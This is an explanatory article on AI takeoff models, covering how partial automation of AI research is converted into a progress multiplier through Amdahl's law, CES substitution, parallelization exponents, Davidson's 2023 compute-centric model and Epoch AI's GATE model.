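# How AI takeoff models turn partial automation of AI research into a speedup

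## Automated shares, speedups and the simplest rule connecting them

An AI takeoff model is a mathematical model of how quickly AI systems improve once they do part of the research that produces their successors. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described the underlying idea that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." This might not happen, because although research speeds up as AI does more of it, ideas also get harder to find and some inputs stay scarce, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Takeoff models quantify these opposing effects.

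Each of these models needs a rule that converts the automated share of research into a progress multiplier. The automated share, written f, is the fraction of research tasks, weighted by their importance before automation, that AI can do. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same company. One uses AI in its research, the other is not allowed to, and neither may add much computing power. If the first gets as far in one week as the second does in five, the multiplier is 5.

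The rule is part of a feedback loop, so an error in it compounds. If a model uses a multiplier of 4 when the true value is 2, its next generation of AI arrives in half the time it should, and that generation then raises the automated share too early. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, the economic model *GATE* (2025) from the research institute Epoch AI, the *AI 2027* supplement and its successor, the AI Futures Model, all convert the automated share into a speedup differently.

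### Speed, labour and progress

The word "speedup" covers several quantities in this literature. Task speed is how quickly one piece of work gets done. Research labour is the total amount of work available from people and AI combined. Software progress is how fast the algorithms improve. An AI that writes a test program in two minutes, where a person needs an hour, has 30 times the person's task speed. A thousand AI copies working at human pace add the labour of a thousand people without making any single task faster. Neither gain determines how fast the software improves, because experiments still have to run and someone still has to decide which ones are worth running.

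Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates show how much these quantities can differ. They suppose that a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies, would make coding about 100 times faster and improvement in AI software about 5 times faster. In a separate exercise, they imagine every researcher at a company working 30 times as fast. Progress speeds up only sevenfold, because each researcher has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Also having 30 times as many workers multiplies the speed of progress by a further 3. These figures are guesses, as they acknowledge, and the sevenfold estimate relies on informal polls, one of which had six respondents.

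Speed and headcount also leave out differences in researchers' ability. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* compares an ordinary AI company with a hypothetical one that has a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and nobody of above-median ability. The author guesses that the ordinary company would match the slow one's progress in a tenth of the time or less.

Figures from working laboratories need the same sorting. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. Technical workers in one survey put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a document from the AI company Anthropic gives roughly 4 times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. None of these figures is a progress multiplier, because the first two are people's impressions of their own output and the last counts only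 one kind of output.

### Amdahl's law from a working week

The simplest rule for converting the automated share of research into a speedup comes from computer engineering. Gene Amdahl used it in 1967 to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Applying it to AI research requires only a record of how a researcher's time is spent.

Suppose the researcher works 40 hours a week. Of these, 36 go to tasks that AI can do, such as writing code and preparing data, and 4 go to tasks it cannot do, such as choosing the next experiment. The automated share is 90%. If AI does its part 30 times as fast as the researcher did, the 36 hours shrink to 1.2. The other 4 hours stay as they were. A week's work now takes 5.2 hours, and 40 divided by 5.2 is 7.7. With f for the automated share and s for the speed of AI relative to a person, the same calculation reads:

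speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Infinitely fast AI would remove the 1.2 hours as well, so the week's work would take 4 hours and the speedup would be 10, or 1/(1 − f). That is the maximum speedup while the 4 hours remain.

AI's finite speed reduces the speedup more as the automated share rises. With AI at 30 times human speed, automating 50% of the work gives a speedup of 1.94 against a ceiling of 2, while automating 99% gives 23 against 100. At 99%, the researcher's part of a week's work takes 24 minutes and the AI's part takes almost 80, so the AI's part is now the slower one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses only the ceiling formula, which assumes that AI never holds up a task it can do. The note puts the automated share in January 2026 at 25 to 50%, which gives a speedup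 of 1.33 to 2. Ignoring AI's finite speed makes little difference at those shares, but it matters a great deal later in the forecast, when the share passes 99%.

The law also depends on how the work is organized. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed division between the two parts of the job among its assumptions. The timesheet example also assumes that the researcher sits idle for 1.2 hours while the AI works, which few researchers would do. If the researcher starts on the next project instead, the 40 hours of human time cover ten projects, and output rises tenfold even with the slower AI. The AI then has to do nine hours' worth of human work for every hour the researcher puts in, which it can manage at 30 times human speed. However, each project still takes 5.2 hours from start to finish, and that delay matters when one result determines what to try next. The same AI therefore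 gives a speedup of 7.7 if each project has to wait for the one before it, or 10 if many projects can run side by side.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's reasoning to people working with AI agents. It contrasts this reasoning with a later argument by the computer scientist John Gustafson that people may use extra capacity to do more routine work in the same time, rather than to finish the same amount sooner.

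Critics have used Amdahl's law to challenge takeoff forecasts, as in the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. One reply holds that the milestones in *AI 2027* already require AI to master its weakest skill, the one that would be the bottleneck. The maximum speedup also rises as automation advances, doubling from 10 to 20 when the automated share goes from 90% to 95%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway progress if automation advances quickly enough, but it finds no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

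### How far one task can make up for another

Amdahl's timesheet contains a fixed list of tasks. A laboratory with almost free coding might change the list. It could test twenty crude variants of an idea where it once thought hard about which one to test, and so use abundant code to make up for scarce judgement. Economists describe this kind of trade with a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Let a be the amount of work going into each automated task and h the amount going into each remaining task, both relative to the time before automation. Then:

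research output = (f · a^ρ + (1 − f) · h^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ sets how far more of one task can make up for less of another. Take the 90% case again, with 30 times as much work on the automated tasks and the same amount as before on the rest. At ρ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes, so the formula becomes a weighted average and research output rises to 27.1 times its old level. At ρ = −1 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and output rises to 7.7 times its old level. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the tasks become perfect complements. The scarcest task then limits the total, so output stays at its old level despite the extra automated work.

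These limits on substitution apply between tasks. An AI can take over coding completely and still do nothing to relieve a shortage of judgement. Within a single task, models usually assume that machines and people are perfect substitutes. The economists Jones and Tonetti, for instance, make this assumption, so in their model automating a task means switching it from people to machines.

Many papers state the same property as an elasticity σ, equal to 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0 for perfect complements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it to work out the most that research can gain when people move to the tasks AI cannot do and AI labour is unlimited:

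ceiling = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0 the ceiling is again 1/(1 − f), or 10 at a share of 90%, but for a different reason. The staff who once covered all the tasks now work on only a tenth of them, so each remaining task gets ten times the people. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.64, the ceiling rises to roughly 370. Moving staff to the remaining tasks accounts for a factor of 10, and abundant automated work making up for scarce human work accounts for a further factor of about 37.

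That number is a limit, and the gain can be far below it. If AI supplies 30 times the labour of the human staff, Tadepalli's formula gives a gain of 28, and no value of ρ in the model could raise it above 31, the total of human and AI labour as a multiple of the human staff's. Still, ρ needs better evidence than it has, because it can move the limit from 10 to 370. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from *GATE* and allows anything from 0 to 0.83. The growth models behind such values draw on estimates of how capital replaces labour across whole economies, which is quite different from how code replaces judgement in an AI laboratory.

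### More workers at once

The calculations so far have concerned research labour or research output. Converting an increase in either into faster software progress takes another step, because researchers working at the same time hinder each other. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, since the owner can build the same factory again. But a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

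Most models express this with a parallelization exponent, λ, making the rate of progress proportional to research input raised to the power λ. Ten times the input makes progress 10 times as fast with λ = 1, 5.0 times as fast with λ = 0.7, and 2.5 times as fast with λ = 0.4. The gain of 7.7 from the working week, treated as labour, falls to 4.2 with λ = 0.7 and 2.3 with λ = 0.4.

The discount for duplicated work should apply to adding people or AI copies in parallel, but not to making everything faster. If everything in a laboratory, experiments included, ran 7.7 times as fast, its researchers would duplicate no more work than before, and its software would improve 7.7 times as fast. Tadepalli's model adds all labour into one figure and then raises it to the power λ, so it discounts speed and numbers alike. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the two separately. They estimate that 30 times as many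 workers would multiply progress by 3, which implies a λ of about 0.32 for numbers alone.

METR's note has an exponent on labour too, which also reflects how heavily research depends on computing power. Its assumed ranges put that exponent between 0.10 and 0.35. Automating 90% of tasks puts ten times the human labour on each remaining task, but with computing power held constant, software improves only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. Treating the tenfold increase in labour as the speedup would therefore overstate progress by a factor of four or more.

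If the exponent λ is constant, enough researchers can push progress to any speed, however small λ is. Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements need several rounds of building and testing. He proposes a ceiling on how much research effort an organisation can absorb at one time, which rises only as the tools for dividing and recombining work improve. He thinks that in the past, researchers were usually scarcer than the means of coordinating them. If so, an exponent fitted to past data could look accurate but stop holding once there are millions of AI copies.

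### What counts as the automated share

The value of f in these formulas depends on what one counts. Suppose a research group does 100 tasks in a month, 90 that take one hour each and 10 that take 40 hours each, and AI can do all the short ones. The automated share is 90% by number of tasks, but 18% by time (90 hours out of 490). If the people on the long tasks earn twice as much per hour, the share by cost is 10%. Amdahl's ceilings on the group's speedup for these three shares are 10, 1.2 and 1.1.

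Counting tasks is a poor measure because it gives a five-minute fix the same weight as a month of analysis. Weighting tasks by time suits the working week, where AI saved hours. Weighting them by cost can be justified more generally. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%, which is close to what "importance" means in the definition of f. But cost includes more than labour. By one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, a company that had automated 90% of its researchers' work would have automated about 30% of its research spending.

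The weights also have to be shares of time before automation. After AI takes over its part of the 40-hour week, the same work takes 5.2 hours, and AI's tasks take up 1.2 of those, or 23%. Putting 23% into the formula would make it look as if AI had hardly helped.

Estimates of the automated share can differ widely even within one company, depending on what counts as automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's AI research its model, Claude, performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August 2026, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It leads or collaborates in more than 90%, and works with full autonomy in none of the areas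 measured. Used as values of f, these shares would give speedup ceilings of 1.35, at least 10, and 1. Tadepalli reports that the underlying index divides the work into 378 categories and weights each by staff time, so all three shares use the same weights and differ only in the standard for "automated".

AI's share of output is another measure. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports below the headline that Claude writes more than 80% of new production code. Amdahl's law would turn an 80% share into a maximum speedup of 5. Yet engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, people wrote about 1.6 times the 2024 total themselves. Much of Claude's code may therefore be code that nobody would have written before, and its share of output is weak evidence of how much of the old work AI has taken over.

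### Three choices that separate the models

Takeoff models with the same automated share can still produce different speedups because of three choices. One is the speed of AI workers. METR's note treats it as effectively unlimited, whereas the AI Futures Model, by METR's account, has AI start out somewhat faster than human coders and speed up over time. In the 90% example, unlimited AI speed gives a speedup of 10, and a finite speed gives 7.7.

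A model also needs a discount for many workers acting in parallel, which must apply either to all research labour or only to added workers. Depending on that choice, ten times the labour can mean ten times the progress or two and a half times.

The remaining choice is human reallocation, the movement of researchers from automated tasks to the tasks AI cannot yet do. *GATE*, which covers workers across the whole economy, allows two extreme assumptions: displaced workers all move smoothly to the remaining tasks, or they leave the workforce for good. If the first assumption is applied to a laboratory whose tasks are perfect complements, with 90% of them automated and AI labour abundant, research output rises tenfold. Under the second, output does not rise, because the remaining tasks have no more researchers than before.

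## Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson models how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He treats this interval as the length of the takeoff, and the median in his simulations is about three years. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published the work, and staff at Epoch AI programmed the simulation, known as the Full Takeoff Model.

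The model is "compute-centric" because it measures AI progress by a single quantity, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He assumes that some amount of computing power, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed.

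Davidson weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020, so he measures the automated share by cost. He counts AI as able to do a task if companies could profitably use it for that task within a year of trying. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

### One step of the simulation

At each step, the model first multiplies the efficiency of AI algorithms, the computing power a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The product, the run's effective compute, determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson measures it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. In his best-guess scenario, AI needs 10^32 FLOP to do 20% of tasks and 10^36 to do all of them.

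The simulation then calculates how many AI workers the available chips can run. AI can replace the people doing a task only once it produces more than they do, and this threshold can rise. If automating email frees people to write code, for example, AI has to outproduce a larger number of programmers. In practice, there are nearly always enough chips. Davidson calculates that by the time anyone could afford a training run of 10^36 FLOP, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of the resulting system.

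Next, a CES function combines AI labour, human labour and the computing power used for experiments into an amount of software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary from Epoch AI, lists two more such functions, one for hardware research and one for goods and services. Their outputs determine how much capital, computing power and automation there is in the next step.

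Software research makes algorithms more efficient, so the next step starts with more effective compute. Larger training runs then produce AI that can do more tasks, and the same chips can run more AI workers on the tasks that AI can already do.

Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, governments and companies in the model "wake up" to what AI could be worth. Human labour in software research then grows by about 25% a year, up from 20%. A growing share of the world's computing power also goes to running AI software researchers. Davidson's summary caps that share at about 20%, but his full report caps it at about 10%.

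### The equations for software research

*Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of Davidson's work, introduces the calculation with a simplified rule:

research input = L^(1 − f) · C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the automated share. As f rises from 0 to 1, research input goes from depending only on people to depending only on AI. AI adds f times the growth rate of C to the growth rate of research input. If effective compute grows 100% a year, AI contributes more growth than the 25% from hiring once f passes 25%. Davidson thinks bottlenecks would raise that threshold, perhaps to 35%.

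The simplified rule contains no lasting bottleneck. As soon as AI does any of the work, enough AI labour can raise research input to any level. The full model therefore uses a CES function with a negative substitution parameter. With people spread evenly over the tasks AI cannot do, h in the earlier CES formula equals 1/(1 − f), which gives:

research input = (f · a^ρ + (1 − f) · (1/(1 − f))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

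As before, research input and a, the work done on each automated task, are measured as multiples of their levels before automation. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, based on evidence he describes as only weakly relevant. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.67, which makes substitution between tasks slightly easier than Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 does. The full model also assigns a fixed share of research tasks to the computing power used in experiments, which neither people nor AI workers can replace.

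Two more equations turn research input into better software:

cumulative research = the sum over time of (research input)^λ

software efficiency = constant · (cumulative research)^r

The full report gives two-thirds as a rough best guess for the parallelization exponent λ. With that value, if AI multiplies research input by 8, software immediately improves 8^λ = 4 times as fast. The gain then shrinks if nothing else changes, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

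### Speedups at partial automation

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and ten equally important tasks, with ten people on each. AI takes over five of the tasks, and the researchers move to the other five, which now have 20 people each. If AI does the work of 20 people on each of its tasks, every task gets twice as much work as before and research input doubles. Extra AI labour raises research input further, but with ρ at −0.5, research input can never exceed eight times its original level.

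Davidson's general formulas give a minimum gain of 1/(1 − f) and a maximum that matches Tadepalli's ceiling, which is 1/(1 − f)^3 at Davidson's value of ρ. The table shows both limits at three automated shares, and an intermediate case where AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs. The intermediate case and the progress multipliers follow from his equations, with λ at two-thirds. All the figures leave out the fixed share for experiments, and including it would lower them.

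| Automated share | AI labour per task | Research input | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal to people's | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 20% | Ten times people's | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | Unlimited | 1.95 | 1.6 |
| 50% | Equal to people's | 2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | Ten times people's | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | Equal to people's | 4 | 2.5 |
| 75% | Ten times people's | 17 | 6.6 |
| 75% | Unlimited | 64 | 16 |

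Davidson expects companies and governments to spend heavily on running AI researchers, so the rows with plentiful AI labour are closer to his simulations than the rows where AI keeps pace with people. Once most tasks are automated, the gains depend heavily on ρ. When 90% of tasks are automated, unlimited AI labour multiplies research input by 1,000 if ρ is −0.5 and by 100 if ρ is −1. With λ at two-thirds, the corresponding progress multipliers are 100 and 22. Weak evidence about ρ therefore makes the forecast least reliable just before full automation, when the model predicts the fastest progress.

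### Speed, duplication and reassignment

The model treats AI labour as a quantity. The simulation does not track individual projects or how long each one takes, so it cannot distinguish between finishing one project sooner and running many side by side. The full report instead gives AI researchers a one-off productivity bonus for thinking faster than people.

Davidson gives AI's research productivity a tenfold bonus for speed. With λ at two-thirds, a thousand people working in parallel make only 100 times as much progress as one person, while one AI thinking a thousand times as fast would make 1,000 times as much. He multiplies productivity by a further 3 because AI needs no sleep or leisure and by 2 for better motivation, for a total factor of 60.

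The simulation combines this factor with its estimate of the computing power needed to run an AI worker, so the bonus has the same effect as adding workers. The exponent λ therefore applies to it too, which reduces the tenfold gain for speed to 4.6. A full tenfold gain would require a factor of about 32 before the exponent is applied. When AI labour is already plentiful, the whole bonus makes little difference until automation is nearly complete. With automation at 50% and AI already doing 100 times as much per task as people, multiplying AI labour by 60 raises research input only from 6.6 to 7.8 times its original level, mostly because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

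In the software equation, λ applies to all research input in each period, from both people and AI. The model therefore discounts input from fast workers in the same way as input from many workers, apart from the one-off bonus.

In the model, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it move immediately to the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone already there. Davidson lists this as a limitation, because slow reassignment would leave fewer people improving AI and delay AGI. He thinks the problem is serious if AI takes over entire jobs, and less serious if it takes over only parts of them. An AI lab is probably closer to the second case, because a researcher who no longer writes code can spend more time planning experiments. But people hired to write code may be worse at planning, which the model doesn't account for.

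### The FLOP gap

At every step, the model calculates f from the size of the largest training run. The FLOP gap, an idea that *GATE* also uses, is how many times more effective training compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them. Based on several kinds of indirect evidence, Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, or four powers of ten, and he considers anything from one to eight powers of ten plausible.

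Evidence from machine learning suggests a gap of about five powers of ten. Davidson estimates that the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. He guesses that two more increases of that size would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them, a gap of about five powers of ten. Projections of later GPT models' benchmark scores give a similar figure. Models are projected to pass 90% on the first benchmark with four or five powers of ten less compute than they need to do so on the last. The full report lowers this benchmark estimate to three because training methods have improved, then adds two because paid work is more varied than benchmarks.

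Some tasks also take far more training than others. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, is about the size of the first GPT model but needed roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to train. If some jobs need that kind of training and others need only training on text, a large gap is likely. Tasks whose results take months to judge could widen it further.

Comparisons of brain size suggest a smaller gap. Davidson estimates from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. If that relationship held over a much larger range, a brain ten times as large would add around 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. He assumes that training compute rises with the square of model size, so the same change in AI would take 100 times the compute, or two orders of magnitude. Comparing chimpanzees with humans gives a gap of one or two orders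 of magnitude.

The comparison with brains probably makes the gap look too small. It assumes that a system improves at everything at once, but machines can be excellent at one task and useless at another. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. AI could therefore become able to do 20% of tasks early because of its unusual strengths and still need far more compute for the rest.

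Davidson's best reason for a smaller gap is that automating part of a job is difficult in practice. He imagines 100 basic tasks and supposes that each job involves 90 of them, and that using AI in a job is worthwhile only once it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learns the basic tasks in random order, it becomes useful in all the jobs at about the same time, shortly before it can do them completely. There would then be little visible automation before full automation, even if AI's abilities had improved steadily.

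The gap also depends on how much compute it takes to train AGI. It cannot be larger than the difference in training compute between AGI and systems that still fall short of 20%, so the full report estimates it at two or three powers of ten if AGI needs 10^30 FLOP, and five or six if it needs 10^38 or more.

The simulation derives the whole automation curve from this one number. Each tenfold increase in training compute automates more tasks than the one before, and going from 1% to 20% of cognitive work takes half as many tenfold increases as going from 20% to 100%. Davidson suspects that the earlier stretch is at least as long as the later one. He shortened it because a longer one could imply that existing AI could already do far more than 1% of the world's cognitive work, which did not fit its revenues. The curve is therefore partly a compromise, which makes the timing of early automation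 uncertain.

### Returns to software research

To estimate r, Davidson's full report compares how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. *AI and Efficiency*, an OpenAI study, found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, a growth rate in efficiency of 52% a year. Davidson's figures for research effort, adapted from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, show spending on computer vision research growing by about 20% a year. Dividing 52 by 20 gives an r of roughly 2.5.

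He then halves it to 1.25, because researchers can test ideas on image benchmarks quickly and he expects slower progress on something nobody has built before, such as AGI. The areas where people measure progress may also be the ones where it is fastest. However, some new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, so measurements on a small image classifier may understate the improvement.

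An r above 1 produces what Davidson calls a software singularity, in which software progress keeps accelerating after full automation even if nobody adds chips. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double cumulative research. If r is above 1, their algorithms become more than twice as efficient in that year, and the same chips can then run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work, but they finish it in less than a year. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Limited computing power for experiments could also stop the acceleration, and r falls as software approaches its physical limits. Davidson nonetheless considers a software singularity more likely than not.

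Including λ leaves this conclusion unchanged. The condition becomes r · λ > 1, but past growth rates can be used to estimate only this product, not r and λ separately. If λ is two-thirds, the estimate of r therefore rises from 1.25 to about 1.9, and the product stays at 1.25.

The data are a greater weakness. In Besiroglu's data, research effort grew 36% a year in language processing, which is closer to today's leading AI systems than computer vision. If language algorithms improved no faster than image classifiers, the same calculation would give an r of 0.7, and progress would slow down instead. Davidson reports that people he consulted thought language models had recently improved faster than that, which would raise r. His simulations allow r to range from 0.8 to 5, so they include both outcomes.

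### How long takeoff lasts

If the gap is four orders of magnitude and only humans work to close it, a rough calculation gives a takeoff of eight years. The full simulation includes more delays, such as the slow response of hardware research to new spending, and raises this to about 12 years. Adding AI's own contribution to research and the economy lowers the figure to five years. Davidson concludes that automation makes AI cross the gap about 2.5 times as fast. This is an average over the whole crossing, so it doesn't show that most of the acceleration comes late.

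The median takeoff time of about three years comes from 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters. It is shorter than in the best-guess scenario for two reasons. The sampling excludes parameter combinations that imply AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 powers of ten. It also allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work. Takeoff lasts 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the simulations and 12.5 years or more in another tenth. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

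For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median time for AI to go from being able to do 20% of them to 100% is longer, at 4.3 years. If those tasks are easier to automate, AI can do 20% of them well before it can do 20% of the work in the wider economy, so this period starts earlier, when progress is slower.

Software improves much faster as full automation approaches. Ten years before, its efficiency doubles every 2.9 years in the median simulation. The doubling time is still 2.4 years when five years remain, then falls to 1.2 years with two years left and about ten weeks with one year left.

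Davidson varied each parameter separately between a cautious and an aggressive value. The compute needed to train AGI changed the length of takeoff most, followed by the FLOP gap, λ and r. The next largest effects came from how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, then the bottleneck from unautomated research tasks (controlled by ρ), and finally how far extra running time can make up for a smaller training run.

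A parameter's place in this ranking depends partly on how wide a range he tested. The order still makes sense for a model that measures the time between two levels of automation, because the FLOP gap sets the distance between those levels, while ρ affects only part of the speed at which AI crosses it. If the question were only how much faster research goes when AI can do 90% of it, ρ would matter more and the FLOP gap would not matter at all.

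### Objections and missing inputs

*Takeoff speeds report* answers several objections to measuring automation as a percentage of tasks. One is that machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. Davidson replies that the pace of automation matters. Automating 90% of tasks might multiply income per person by ten, which is growth of around 1% a year if it takes 300 years, but more than 20% a year if it takes ten.

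A more difficult objection is that the list of tasks changes. If new kinds of work appear that AI cannot do, automating all the tasks of 2020 is not full automation. Davidson answers that the model already makes tasks AI cannot do more important as automation proceeds, and that anyone who expects many new ones can choose a lower ρ. He answers the opposite objection, that AI will create valuable new ways of working, by suggesting a higher ρ. ρ therefore has to account for both of these opposing changes as well as the substitution it was meant to describe. This makes ρ harder to estimate, because a value measured in the existing economy would reflect neither change.

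Newly automated tasks may also yield less at first than the model assumes, because a system that has just learned a task may be expensive to run or need constant checking. The definition of automation partly accounts for this, since a task counts only when AI can do it profitably and in sufficient quantity. Davidson acknowledges that the first AI able to do a valuable task may cost a lot to run, but he generally expects AI to be cheaper than people. The model treats all automated tasks as equally productive per unit of AI labour, with no period of learning or adjustment.

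Automation can make further automation easier, because a company that has standardized one task for AI has often done some of the preparation for the next. The model omits this effect and ties each task's automation only to the size of the largest training run. Davidson thinks including it would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A sudden jump to full automation would have to happen without this preparation, while a long transition would leave plenty of time for it.

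The model also omits data and training environments. Davidson suggests that a fuller model could replace the FLOP gap with a combined gap that either more compute or better data could help to cross. Investment and automation would increase the supply of data just as they increase computing power. But the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years, unlike algorithmic efficiency and computing power per dollar. Takeoff would be slower than in the simulations if good data takes a long time to produce, and could be faster if AI can produce it quickly.

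Davidson's own forecast allows for some of these gaps. He lengthens takeoff by about 30% to account for delays in using AI, moving people between tasks and gathering data. He also adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI's abilities might improve in a sudden jump. After these adjustments, his median takeoff is still three years for the whole economy and five for software and hardware research.

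## Epoch's GATE model, where automation acts through research spending

Davidson's simulation assigns AI workers directly to software research, but in *GATE* they produce ordinary goods and services. Their work raises the world's output, and some of that output pays for software research that makes AI more efficient. More efficient AI can then do more of the world's work.

The automated share in *GATE*, f, covers tasks in the whole economy. If f is 50%, AI can do half of the world's labour tasks. No equation divides AI research into tasks that AI can and cannot do, and according to a footnote in the paper, this version of the model leaves out the automation of research. The automated share within an AI laboratory could be much higher or lower than f, so putting f into Amdahl's law would not give a speedup for AI research.

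### From training runs to automated tasks

*GATE* takes the FLOP gap from Davidson's model and connects its two ends with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because a system can do harder tasks if it runs for longer. C₀ is the level at which automation starts to rise from its initial share, f₀, and C₁ is the level at which AI can do every task. By default, f₀ is 10%, C₁ is 10^36.5 FLOP, and C₀ is about six powers of ten lower. Between those levels, every tenfold increase in C automates another 15% of the world's tasks, whereas in Davidson's model each tenfold increase automates more than the last.

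The initial 10% is an assumption rather than a direct observation. Epoch's researchers chose it partly because it makes their equations match the share of world output that went to computing by the 2000s, about 0.1%.

### Digital workers and output

Being able to do a task is different from doing a lot of it. The model measures the amount of AI labour in "digital workers":

digital workers on a task = running compute assigned to the task / compute needed to replace one person on it

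By default, replacing one person for a year takes 10^15 FLOP for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. The first figure is loosely based on early software for recognizing printed characters. The second is based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which Epoch's researchers raised because the brain is unusually efficient. The default estimate of the computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025 is 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for a sufficiently capable system to supply 10,000 digital workers for the hardest task. If the system's training run were ten times too small for that task, it could compensate by running for longer, but each worker would then need 100 times as much compute, leaving only 100 workers.

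Like Davidson's simulation, this calculation gives the amount of labour but not how fast each AI works. Ten digital workers could be ten AI copies working at human pace or one copy working ten times as fast, and the equations would be the same in either case.

The paper acknowledges a related omission in training, where some steps have to happen in sequence however many chips are available. It cites an estimate that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. That estimate is in physical FLOP, while the model's thresholds are in effective FLOP. But even with software at the default ceiling of 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency, a run of 10^36.5 effective FLOP would need 10^32.5 physical FLOP. The longest running time the model allows would reduce this to 10^30, which is still within the range where the delays could matter.

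People and digital workers then combine in a CES function, which feeds into a standard formula for output:

labour input = (average over all tasks of workers^ρ)^(1/ρ)

output = A · (labour input)^0.65 · capital^0.35

"Workers" means people plus digital workers on tasks AI can do, and people alone on the rest. The default ρ is −0.65. A, the general level of technology, stays constant, so AI raises output by adding workers and paying for more capital, but not by inventing better medicines or materials. Users can also add a fixed input such as land, which has no weight by default.

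### From output to software research

A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker used in economic models, divides each year's output among consumption, chips, other capital, hardware research and software research. The planner also decides how much computing power goes to training AI and how much to running it, aiming to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time. By default, the planner knows in advance how automation will unfold, so research spending can rise well before automation does, in anticipation of later benefits.

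Spending on software research, I, determines how quickly software efficiency, S, improves:

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

S starts at 1 in 2025. At that point, I is $5 billion a year and S is growing at a rate of 70% a year, doubling about once a year. φ slows progress as the easier ideas run out, and θ is a constant chosen to make the equation match the starting growth rate.

Epoch's researchers used total spending to "avoid the complexities of explicitly tracking" human and AI labour. They say that users can lower λ if they think scarce human researchers will hold progress back, and that money becomes a more relevant measure as AI replaces people in research. But λ is fixed throughout a simulation, so it cannot start low while research depends on people and rise once money can buy AI researchers.

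The default value of λ combines two estimates. Data on the chess program Stockfish suggest that progress rises with research labour to the power 0.4. Labour in turn rises with spending to the power 0.35, so ten times the money buys only 2.2 times the labour. Multiplying the two exponents gives λ = 0.14, so ten times the spending makes software progress 10^0.14 = 1.38 times as fast, before accounting for diminishing returns. Doubling the speed of progress takes about 140 times the spending.

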